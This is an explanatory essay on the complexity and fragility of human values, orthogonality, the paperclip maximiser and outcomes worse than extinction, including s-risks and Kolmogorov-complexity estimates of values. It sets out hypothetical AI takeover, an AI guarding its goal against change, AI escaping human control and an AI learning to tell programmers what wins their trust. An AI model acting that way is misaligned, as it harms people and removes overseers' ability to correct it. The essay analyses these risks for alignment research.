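# Complexity and fragility of value, and AI outcomes worse than extinction

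## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Complexity of value is the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short rule or computer program captures them. Fragility of value is the thesis that if a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) strongly optimised for a goal missing a small part of those values, the resulting future could have almost no worth. The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out both theses in essays between 2007 and 2009. The theses matter most to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

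Together the two theses support the prediction that an AI that gained control of the future with a slightly wrong goal would leave it without anything worth having. Some writers predict a worse future, in which vast numbers of beings suffer and extinction would therefore have been preferable, but that prediction requires additional premises.

### Values, proxies and optimisation pressure

The argument simplifies humanity's true values into a function V, which assigns a number to any complete future, or "outcome", with higher numbers for the futures people would prefer on reflection. Nobody has written V down, and people may disagree too deeply for a single V to exist. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about preventing suffering, assumes a single coherent V only for the sake of an example on his site Reducing Suffering, and most of the literature also treats V as a simplifying assumption.

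The objective the AI actually pursues is a function U. U is a proxy when it stands in for V but differs from it. The AI picks the outcome x* with the highest U among those it can bring about, and people get V(x*). Optimisation pressure is how strongly the AI pushes the world towards outcomes with the highest U. It grows as the AI becomes able to reach more outcomes and search them better.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates this with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that rewinds events with a probability the user sets for each outcome. If the user sets the chance of a rewind at 99% when a coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, the odds of ending up with tails go from even to 99 to 1. In the example, a fire traps the user's mother in a building. The user, who is in a wheelchair and cannot reach her, tells the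 device to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

The proxy here is distance from the centre. It seemed safe because most ways a person would think of to get someone away from a fire leave her alive, but the device selects whatever scores well, whether or not she survives. More power makes this worse. Yudkowsky notes that a nuclear weapon would score higher than the gas explosion, and flinging her body out of the Solar System would score higher than both.

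In May 2024 he added a note to the essay because people were citing it as a claim that superintelligent AI would fail to understand human values. His claim is instead about how much information has to go into an AI's goals. An AI might correctly predict that the user would hate the explosion and still go on maximising distance.

### Orthogonality and the paperclip maximiser

The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, so a highly intelligent AI would not necessarily drop a silly goal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sets out the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He makes a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted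 to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, but this is compatible with the thesis because a system could plan superbly while lacking something else that full rationality requires.

One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Another wants as many paperclips as possible in its future light cone, the region of space and time it could ever affect. This paperclip maximiser has become the standard example of a powerful AI whose goal has nothing to do with human values. It would have a reason to destroy people and their cities even without ill will, because their matter could be made into paperclips. It would also have a reason to protect its present goal, because a future self that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips.

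Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which goals real AI systems will have. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Even the broad version does not imply that a good goal is hard to specify. Yudkowsky points out in *Complexity of value*, a LessWrong Wiki article, that if an AI needed barely more code to do right by people than to maximise diamonds, building a benevolent AI might be fairly easy, even though diamond maximisers would also be possible. Complexity of value is the additional claim that doing right by people takes much more code.

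### A scale with extinction at zero

Judging whether an outcome is worse than extinction requires a scale that includes extinction. The simplest scale assigns zero to a future with no people or other sentient beings, positive values to good futures, and negative values to futures dominated by suffering. Philosophers dispute whether extinction belongs at zero, but this convention makes the argument easy to state.

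In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use gambles to define how much better one future is than another. If a coin toss between a very good future, a "eutopia", and near-term extinction would be better than the certainty of some lesser future, then eutopia is more than twice as good as that lesser future. On a scale where extinction is 0 and eutopia is 1, the lesser future is below 0.5.

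The same method assigns values below zero. A future has a value of −1 if a coin toss between it and eutopia would be as good as extinction. It has a value of −9 if a gamble with a 90% chance of eutopia and a 10% chance of that future would be as good as extinction.

Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017) use a cruder measure in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They score a mostly happy life as +1, never existing as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. A population of four billion happy and six billion unhappy people therefore scores minus two billion, which is worse than if nobody existed. Sotala and Gloor distinguish a world in which the unhappy outnumber the happy at some moment from one in which they do so across everyone who will ever live. Only the second puts the whole future below zero, because happy later generations could outweigh a miserable one.

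A future can also have zero value even if people survive. Sotala and Gloor use the term "value extinction" for a case in which some form of humanity survives but an AI controls the future according to values that everyone alive today would find worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a similar case, in which a superintelligence conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

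### S-risk and hyperexistential risk

Two terms with different meanings describe the worst outcomes. Sotala and Gloor use "s-risk", short for suffering risk, to mean a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* uses Yudkowsky's term "hyperexistential risk" for any advanced AI whose outcome is worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily.

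The s-risk definition counts only the amount of suffering and ignores any good that exists beside it, so a future can qualify as an s-risk even if its total value is far above zero. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Gloor, gives the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Judged by counting lives, this future is extremely good, but it contains more suffering than has ever existed on Earth.

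A hyperexistential risk, by contrast, depends on the total. It can involve too little suffering to count as an s-risk. If an AI tormented eight billion people for a year and then killed them, the outcome would be worse than if it had killed them quickly, but the suffering would not approach an astronomical scale. The term "hyperexistential risk" also applies only to AI, whereas an s-risk can come from human cruelty or from the spread of wild animals to other planets.

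| Future | Place on the scale | S-risk? | Hyperexistential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁵ happy beings, 10²⁵ unhappy ones | Far above zero | Yes | No |
| Paperclips and no sentient beings | Zero | No | No |
| An AI torments everyone on Earth for a year, then kills them | Slightly below zero | No | Yes |
| An AI fills galaxies with beings who mostly suffer | Far below zero | Yes | Yes |

Writers also differ on how s-risks relate to existential risks, Bostrom's term for risks that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The LessWrong Wiki's *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* and the survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) both treat s-risks as one kind of existential risk. Althaus and Gloor's example does not fit that classification, because a future with 10³⁵ happy beings has hardly lost its potential. The s-risks relevant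 to outcomes worse than extinction are those that would make the future's total value negative.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms the whole argument runs as follows.

1. Human values are complex: no short rule captures them.
2. They are fragile: under strong optimisation, a goal that lacks a small part of them leads to a future of almost no worth.
3. The goals of powerful AI systems will differ from human values.
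4. Some of those differing goals lead below zero rather than to zero.
5. Such cases are likely enough, or bad enough, to matter.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because something can be complex without being fragile. One misprint in a telephone directory spoils only one entry, and human values might be complex in the same way. Simple things can also be fragile. For example, a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless. Premise 3 is a forecast about engineering, and it could be false even if the first two premises are true, for instance if AI systems learn from examples what nobody can write down.

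If premises 1 to 3 are all true, the conclusion is an empty future, with a value near zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as a product of many factors. In the simplest version, each factor lies between 0 (wholly absent) and 1 (fully present). If the AI's goal omits one factor, nothing in the AI's ranking protects it, so it may well end up near 0 and bring the whole product down with it. But the product can't be negative. For V to fall below zero, it needs a separate term that subtracts for suffering, and that term has to be large in the outcome the AI ranks highest, which premises 1 to 3 don't address.

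Yudkowsky's forecast in *Value is Fragile*, published in January 2009, fits this arithmetic. He was answering readers who were content to leave the future to alien minds with strange joys. He replied that without detailed inheritance from human morality, the future would very probably look "dull. Pointless." A mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one experience forever. His recurring image is a universe tiled with paperclips, which involves no torment. An older version of the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* has a looser definition, which refers to results most people would find "unacceptable". That word covers hellish futures as well as empty ones, but the article predicts "a dull, boring loss".

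The suffering in premise 4 must therefore come from another source. Yudkowsky describes an AI that contains an exact copy of V but, through some error, pursues −V. Tomasik considers near misses, AIs whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that makes matters worse. They might create many creatures of the kind people sympathise with and give them bad lives. Sotala and Gloor add indifferent AIs, which might build suffering minds as workers or run them in simulations because doing so was useful. None of these scenarios requires values to be complex. Someone who cared only about increasing happiness and reducing suffering would have just as much to fear from an AI that pursued the opposite of their values.

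Althaus and Gloor draw one link from fragility to premise 4. They argue in a footnote that if only a few arrangements of matter count as highly valuable, then more arrangements probably count as strong suffering, so an indifferent process is more likely to produce strong suffering than high value by accident. This gives premise 4 only modest support, because some arrangements, such as paperclips, involve neither value nor suffering, and we can't infer from the number of possible arrangements which ones an AI would have reason to build.

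The disagreement over premise 5 starts with how likely outcomes worse than extinction are. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls hyperexistential catastrophe "a much smaller target" than ordinary catastrophe, because most simple goals would lead an AI only to kill everyone, and he adds that even tiny probabilities of it are worth avoiding. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, also thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. Althaus and Gloor reply to this kind of doubt that astronomical suffering could come about in many separate ways, so the chance of at least one may be fairly high even if each is improbable. The two sides are partly measuring different things. If a paperclip maximiser used some suffering workers, their suffering would add to Althaus and Gloor's total, while Yudkowsky defines hyperexistential catastrophe by comparison with a paperclip universe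 that he treats as empty.

Severity can make up for low probability, but it may have to be extreme. Suppose, with made-up figures, that extinction has a 10% chance and a value of 0, a future worse than extinction has a 0.1% chance and a value of −m, and otherwise the future is good, with a value of 1. Compared with the good future, extinction loses 1 and the bad future loses 1 + m, so the two risks have equal expected loss when m is 99. On these figures, someone who thinks no future could be 99 times as bad as a good one is good will rank extinction as the larger risk.

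### How the argument developed

The first half of the argument is older than the second. Yudkowsky made the case in the Outcome Pump essay of November 2007 and in *Value is Fragile* in 2009, then in a paper for AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. The paper circulated as *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* and appears in the proceedings as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. Bostrom's statement of orthogonality followed in 2012. Yudkowsky later used Arbital to restate complexity and fragility, in an article last updated in April 2016, and to distinguish hyperexistential risk from ordinary catastrophe.

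Other writers approached the subject mainly out of concern about suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) asked whether a paperclip maximiser might be harmless once everyone was dead. He answered that it might be, but that a generally intelligent one would have reason to do science, perhaps on sentient creatures, and would need a great many robots, which might be sentient too. He added that some paperclip maximisers might cause far more suffering than a friendly AI, and others less. If he is right, the paperclip universe may have negative value. Althaus wrote about near misses in 2014. His 2016 essay with Gloor credits Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risks", and Sotala and Gloor published a journal paper on the subject in 2017.

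Recent literature also covers risks other than AI with the wrong goals. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) list human misuse and misaligned AI among the sources of large-scale suffering, but they emphasize AI that escapes human control while faithfully holding people's current, flawed values. On this view, the future could contain suffering on a vast scale even if premise 3 is false.

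## How much information human values contain

Premise 1 is that human values are complex, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, a concept from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, describes it as roughly the object's compressed size.

### Measuring complexity by program length

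A program can print a string of a million binary digits with a single instruction if the string is just 01 repeated 500,000 times. The only part of that instruction that grows with the string is the number of repetitions, which takes 19 bits to write. A string that records a million coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern that a program could use, so the shortest program that prints it has to contain nearly the whole string.

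V is a function, but it has a complexity in the same sense: the length of the shortest program that computes it. (A program for −V is the same program with a minus sign added, so V and −V are almost equally complex.)

The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Putting an interpreter in front of a program lets it run in another language and adds only the interpreter's length. That addition is the same for every object, so it hardly matters for very long ones. For short objects it can make up most of the total, because the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out. Someone could even design a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole of V.

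"High" complexity therefore has to mean high in an ordinary language with no human concepts built in, and high by more than the length of any reasonable interpreter. In his Arbital article, now part of the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky uses one page of code in Python, a common programming language, as his yardstick. On this measure, a difference between 500 and 1,000 bytes would mean little, but a difference between a page and a library would remain in any sensible language.

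No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a billion bits and print that string. But then a program far shorter than a billion bits would produce the string, contradicting its complexity. The length of any program that outputs an object is still an upper bound on the object's complexity.

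Lower limits are much harder to prove. Shen gives a proof that any sound formal theory of arithmetic or sets has a ceiling on how complex it can prove any particular string to be. He estimates that for most natural choices the ceiling is at most 100,000 bits, about 12,500 bytes. A million coin tosses would almost certainly produce a string more complex than that, but nobody could prove that it was. So a single short program for V would refute the thesis of complexity, but the case for the thesis has to rest on indirect evidence.

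### The counting argument

Yudkowsky's general reason for expecting attempts to compress human values to fail is that most strings don't compress. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. A program of at most 990 bytes has at most 7,920 bits, and only 2⁷⁹²¹ − 1 strings are that short. Each program prints at most one string, so the share of 1,000-byte strings that compress to 990 bytes is less than

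2⁷⁹²¹ / 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁷⁹,

or about one in 6 × 10²³. The LessWrong Wiki article gives the bound as 1 in 1,024, which is true but extremely loose. That is 2⁻¹⁰, roughly the right figure for a saving of ten bits, whereas the example saves ten bytes. The general rule, given in *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method*, is that at least 1 − 1/2ᶜ of all strings resist any shortening by more than c bits. It holds in every programming language, although the few strings that do compress differ from one language to another.

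The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to strings drawn at random, with every string equally likely. Compression programs are useful because the files people keep on their computers are far from random. A string can also look random but have a very short description. For example, the first thousand bytes of π show no obvious pattern, yet a program of a few lines can print them.

The count also doesn't determine how long V's shortest program is, because every object's shortest program hardly compresses at all, whether it is 50 bytes long or 50 million. The figure of 1,000 bytes is an assumption of the example, and anyone who thinks that values follow a simple rule will reject it. The argument does support a modest presumption against such a rule. If human values contain many facts that look unrelated, someone who proposes a short rule behind them needs to give a reason for expecting one.

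### Frankena's list and the meaning of happiness

In the LessWrong Wiki article, Yudkowsky claims that value consists of a large number of independent facts that no single simple rule generates, which he calls intrinsic complexity. His second claim, incompressibility, is that attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction to an AI will happen to produce highly valuable outcomes either. His third claim is fragility, and he argues that the three together imply the complexity of value thesis.

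He makes the case that intrinsic complexity is plausible with a list of things people value for their own sake, taken from the 1973 edition of the philosopher William Frankena's *Ethics*. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, justice, achievement, freedom, security, novelty and a good reputation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, almost every philosopher who has addressed what has intrinsic value has given an answer that appears on the list in some form. The entry notes one conspicuous omission, the value that some people find in wilderness or in animal species.

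A sceptic might reply that people want most of these things only as means to one of the others. Freedom, for example, tends to make people happier. Yudkowsky answers by asking what a much more powerful agent would do. An AI that cared only about happiness might well give people more freedom if it could change the world only slightly. With enough power, it would find a better way to produce happiness, such as creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would have no reason to preserve freedom. If people object to that outcome, they don't value freedom only for the happiness it brings.

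Frankena's list runs to fewer than a hundred words, so the number of items can't by itself make V long. Its length has to come from defining each item and from the trade-offs between them, which the list leaves out. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty of defining an item with an imagined dialogue about "worthwhile happiness", which he introduces as "a very bad example" that may still give a useful intuition. The AI first proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. Its human teachers explain that beliefs should be true and relationships real, and the AI then asks what makes a relationship good.

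Each question arises because the earlier answers don't settle it. Yudkowsky concludes that writing the definition by hand would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule to recognise pictures of cats, which he considers impossible. The comparison supports the claim that nobody could write V down, but it doesn't rule out an AI acquiring V another way, since programs have learned to recognise cats from examples. The dialogue also depends on an AI that starts out knowing nothing about people, and an AI that had already learned about them, for example from novels, would need less explained to it.

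### Whether values have a simple core

Yudkowsky thinks that finding out the truth, unlike human values, has a simple core. Much of it consists of preferring simpler hypotheses and updating them on evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to answer questions such as where to find fruit and which snakes are poisonous, and the same brains later worked out general relativity. They could do so because all these problems called for the same basic method.

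If values had a core like this, an AI that learned to act well in a small but varied set of moral situations might also act well in situations unlike any of them. However, the LessWrong Wiki article predicts that such an AI may fail on the next unfamiliar problem. The article recommends being suspicious of an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers with no clear source, on the grounds that the AI has more probably learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

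Some evidence, partly from language models, suggests that human values contain relatively little information. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that a few channels in the brain drive human motivation, so human values may vary along about ten dimensions instead of a thousand. A commenter on the essay adds that models trained to write bad code also start to give false medical advice and support Hitler, and that one or a few directions in the model's internal activity often control the change. This suggests that the models have a notion of good and evil that extends across very different subjects.

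Another commenter replies that a direction is different from a description. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number, because the number is meaningful only in combination with everything else the model has learned. The first commenter largely accepts this and offers a cruder limit, that a model with eight billion parameters takes up about 8 gigabytes, so a decent approximation of goodness must fit into less than that. The evidence from language models is therefore relevant to how widely moral learning generalises, but is of little use for judging whether V is short.

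### One value or many

The philosophical tradition most opposed to complexity of value is hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Epicurus and names Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick as its most thorough exponents. On this view V seems very short, because it is just total pleasure minus total pain.

Hedonism is a kind of monism, the view that there is only one ultimate value. Pluralists hold that there are several and that none of them reduces to the others. Monism has been the predominant view in the history of philosophy, according to the philosopher Blum, but few contemporary authors defend it. Monism's current unpopularity supports Yudkowsky's thesis, but less than it appears to, because monists and pluralists disagree about how many fundamental values there are, while Kolmogorov complexity measures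 the length of their definitions.

The number of values a theory contains does not determine the length of V. The English philosopher G. E. Moore, for instance, was a monist about goodness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), he thought goodness was a single property with no parts, which many different things possess and which people know through a special faculty of intuition. A programmer could not implement that description, and a program that picks out the things with this one property might still need to be long. A pluralist, on the other hand, might believe in three values that can each be defined in one line, and V would then be short.

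Pleasure itself may take many words to define, and a hedonist also needs an account of pain. People use "pleasure" for both intellectual and bodily experiences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hedonist has to show that these are one thing. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill ranked the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body regardless of quantity, which on one reading gives him at least two basic values.

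*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) shows how much the result of maximising pleasure depends on the definition of pleasure. One theory in neuroscience describes pleasure as a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations. A very powerful AI that maximised pleasure in this sense might alter people's brains to apply as much gloss as possible to a single experience that is easy to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground. If the programmers instead defined pleasure as any reward signal, whether in a brain or in a computer, the AI might build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest number it could hold. Both definitions are short, and a hedonist who rejects both futures has to add more conditions, which increases V.

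Some hedonists may not reject these worlds. Muehlhauser and Helm infer from people's dislike of them that people value things other than pleasure. Moore had used a similar test. He thought it absurd to prefer a world of pure pleasure to one that had slightly less pleasure but also contained knowledge, love and beauty. A hedonist can answer that these reactions are prejudices, and that V wouldn't include them because it is the ranking people would endorse on reflection.

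This reply is hard to dismiss because nobody knows which values people would keep after reflection. One person might decide that the dislike of repetition is a quirk of human psychology, like a craving for sugar, and stop caring about it, while another might decide to protect it. Yudkowsky grants that the thesis can't be definitely established without a sufficiently precise account of what makes values correct, and that there is no central proof that every simple proposal must fail. His evidence is past failures, including Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce it to better compression of sensory information.

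A shorter goal might also do well enough without being equivalent to V. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that agents with complex values could still create a simple future. If so, an AI with a simple goal could in principle aim at the same future, but this would help only if people knew in advance which simple future it was.

### Genes, brains and experience

Biology seems to limit how complex values can be, because people grow from a genome of finite length. *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* puts the human genome at about 6.2 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, counting the copies from both parents. The two copies are nearly identical, so the usual measure is a single copy of about 3.1 billion letters, or about 775 megabytes at two bits per letter. Most of it probably does very little. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022)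 estimates that the relevant part is 10 to 15 percent at most, or 75 to 115 megabytes, some of which describes organs other than the brain. These figures are rough, partly because information has several definitions and, as Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* explains, the choice between them matters a great deal for DNA.

One commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* objects that DNA is more like the seed of a computer-generated landscape than a full description of an organism, and that the process that interprets it adds complexity. The mathematics mostly supports the bound. For any computable process f, the complexity of the output f(x) exceeds that of the input x by at most a constant that depends on f but not on x. Growth from an egg can therefore add only the information in the rules of chemistry and the machinery of the cell to what is in the genome. If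 both have fairly short descriptions, the bound holds for everything that people inherit.

The bound does not refute the thesis. A hundred megabytes can hold tens of thousands of pages, and Yudkowsky's standard was one page. A more serious objection is that only a small part of the genome can concern values. A reader of John Wentworth's talk on alignment asked how complexity of value could be true if people inherit perhaps tens or hundreds of items, each about as complex as a fuzzy face detector.

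Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* by distinguishing human values from the generators of human values. The generators may be fairly simple, but they take in a lot of data from the world and produce complex values. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* makes the related argument that genes can't refer directly to concepts a person learns only after birth, so they probably specify simple learning machinery, and the values form later.

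A comment on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* explains that a simple reward doesn't imply simple values, because what a mind learns depends on its training data as well as its rewards. A child's brain may reward a few basic things, such as food and the approval of others, but what the child comes to care about depends on the language, friendships and stories around it. So the limit on V is roughly the information in the genome plus the relevant information in experience, and the second part may be much larger.

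This saves the thesis but somewhat weakens the idea of a single V. If values depended on every detail of a person's upbringing, each person would have different ones. Values that nearly everyone shares presumably depend on features of life that nearly everyone shares, and those features contain much less information than a whole biography. Another commenter on Wentworth's talk notes that Stone Age people had nearly the same genes as people today but different values. Yet another objects to setting aside genes that have nothing to do with the brain, since a thyroid disorder can change a person's mood and therefore the values they express.

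Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, so the thesis is doubtful if taken literally. The laws of physics may be quite short, and a program could use them to simulate the universe from its beginning, find humanity and read off its values. The only long part might be the instructions for finding humanity. Yudkowsky considers a program of this kind that reruns evolution and discards a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humans. He excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would mistreat an enormous number of simulated minds. His thesis is therefore about goals that people could reliably identify and run by acceptable means.

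### Complexity given human data

A program that computes V can be shorter if it receives related information as input. The conditional complexity of x given y, written C(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Shen explains that if you want to send x to a friend who already has a similar text y, your message can be much shorter. For example, someone who owns the first edition of an encyclopedia needs only the corrections to reconstruct the second.

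The shortest description of V may therefore be very long on its own but short given human brains or human writings. A program with a complete record of human brains as input would only have to describe how to extract V from it. A comment on *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* makes the same point about a snapshot of the internet, and adds that V's complexity given such data is much lower and more relevant to AI systems whose goals come from that data.

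The essay estimates the complexity of human values at 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes. The range is so wide partly because its two ends rest on different assumptions. The upper end represents a hundred thick books on each of a hundred subjects, from medicine to sociology. The lower end is close to a guess at how much parents learn about raising children, and it assumes the AI also has a language model that can predict how people would react to things.

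| Basis of the estimate | Size | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant part of the genome | 75–115 megabytes | Chemistry, the cell, and everything a person learns after conception |
| A language model with eight billion parameters | At most 8 gigabytes | Very little, but it covers all of the model's knowledge and only approximates goodness |
| A hundred books on each of a hundred subjects | 100 gigabytes to 1 terabyte | A reader with roughly human intelligence |
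| What parents learn about raising children | About 100 megabytes | A language model that can predict people's reactions |

None of these figures measures the length of V given human data, which is unknown. The instructions would have to specify whose values count, what to do when people disagree, and how people should reflect before the program treats their answers as final. According to the LessWrong Wiki article, no one has yet found a simple rule that derives people's true values from observations of them. Such a rule could still be far shorter than V.

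This is why Yudkowsky limits the thesis to what he calls "non-meta" solutions. In a meta solution, the AI works out what to want indirectly, by studying people. One example is coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Another is an AI that notices ambiguities in its instructions and asks about them. The thesis rules out only a short, complete goal that programmers write in directly. Extending it to meta solutions would mean claiming that C(V|human data) is high, which neither Frankena's list nor the counting argument supports.

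Yudkowsky had drawn a similar practical conclusion in 2011. The abstract of *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* describes two common reactions to the problem of making a self-improving AI turn out well. Some people propose a simple design that supposedly suffices, and others reply that constraining the AI is undesirable or unnecessary. Yudkowsky argues that the problem is solvable, though not simply, and recommends that the AI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a basis for further reflection. He therefore treats the complexity of value as a reason to prefer a design that learns values over a simple one. Premise 3 of the argument depends on the separate question of whether an AI can learn values this way.

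Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in a comment on the Arbital article that the degree of complexity matters much for policy. He distinguished two cases. In the first, what people want is so simple, and they are so sure of it, that they would irrevocably commit to an exact specification in the near future. In the second, either the simplicity or the confidence is missing. He thought humanity was more or less obviously in the second case, and would be even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible. Given that, he was not yet convinced that the complexity of values makes any practical difference.

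The reply beneath Christiano's comment is that the difference matters for limited tasks. If people were unsure only about humanity's long-term future, and had a simple, reliable way to tell good results from catastrophic ones in limited tasks, they could build an AI to do those tasks and postpone the rest. That plan is much less safe if it is also hard to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without covering the galaxies in pink cars, or to pause when someone presses the pause button. This only partly answers Christiano, because it concerns how long the instructions for a safe limited task must be, and those could be short even if V contains a lot of information.

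## Why leaving out one value could remove most of a future's worth

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that some dimensions of human value, though not all, matter so much that losing any one of them would make the future worthless, even if an AI's goal preserved all the others. On his view, an AI's goal could therefore contain most of a description of human values that runs to many volumes and still lead to a future without value. He gives three examples of such dimensions.

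### Three missing values

The first example is a mind that has every human value except boredom. It still cares about having an excellent experience but has no reason to want a different one next, so it uses everything it can reach to repeat the best one it can find forever.

Every agent has to divide its time between looking for better options and using the best one it has found so far, a trade-off computer scientists call exploration versus exploitation. A very intelligent mind would therefore have a reason to try new things, but Yudkowsky expects most possible optimisers to explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best thing they have found. Humans get bored without a steady supply of novelty, which they want for its own sake. He thinks evolution happened to give people this trait and that other minds need not share it.

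The second mind knows which feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether those feelings are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. A powerful optimiser would produce only the feelings because they are easier to produce than the events that normally cause them. A real discovery can take years of work and may never come, so the work is wasted if only the feeling counts. Putting boredom back into this mind's goal might not help, because a constant feeling of novelty could satisfy it.

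The third mind values everything people value except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Its goal gives it no reason to prefer a conscious machine to an unconscious one that does the same work, so it builds whichever takes fewer resources. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this case is possible. If nothing could do the work without being conscious, experience would survive as a by-product.

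He argues that once one of these values is gone, it will not come back, because only an agent that already had it would have a reason to restore it. But his judgment of the three futures depends on his own values. A hedonist would rate the first two highly if the experiences were pleasant enough.

### Nine digits out of ten

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, compares human values to a telephone number in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). MIRI argues that a goal that is 90% right doesn't deliver 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's number doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to him. It therefore thinks of a good goal as a threshold to pass, not something to improve 10% at a time.

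In his LessWrong Wiki article, Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about an imagined 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. The value created by the resulting AI would fall rapidly as someone began to alter the definition. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might create 0% of the value instead of 95%, for instance if it understood everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to live it.

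The missing 50 bytes in this example are carefully chosen. If they had instead recorded how quickly people tire of a favourite song, the future might have been nearly as good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), repeats an observation by the researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's cases are all rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. These three hand-picked cases support his original claim that some single omissions are disastrous, but they are weak evidence for the broader claim about altering the definition, which seems to cover small changes in general.

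Counting bytes is also a poor test, because the damage from a lost byte depends on how the information is encoded. A photograph stored as a plain list of a million pixels is still recognisable after losing 5% of them. One wrong byte in a compressed copy can ruin most of the picture. The shortest possible description of anything has almost no redundancy, so nearly any change to it does great damage, whether it describes human values or a photograph.

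The length of a goal doesn't determine how fragile it is. "As many happy, conscious beings as possible" is only a few words, but an AI whose goal left out the word "conscious" might create nothing of value.

### Adding and multiplying

A small model shows what fragility does depend on. Suppose an AI has a budget of 1 to divide among ten goods, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom. Each good yields the square root of what the AI spends on it, so early spending on a good achieves more than later spending. If the value of the future is the sum of the ten yields, then

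V = √x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x₁₀,

where the ten amounts add up to 1. The best plan spends 0.1 on each good, and V is 10 × √0.1, or 3.16.

Now suppose the AI's goal leaves out the tenth good. The AI spends 1/9 on each of the other nine, and V is 9 × √(1/9), or 3.00. The future has lost only 5% of its value, even though one good has disappeared.

If V is instead the product of the ten yields, an AI that leaves out the tenth good makes the same choice, because an even split also maximises the product of nine. But V is now zero, because the tenth yield is zero. The two versions of V differ only in how they combine the goods, and they take about the same amount of information to write down.

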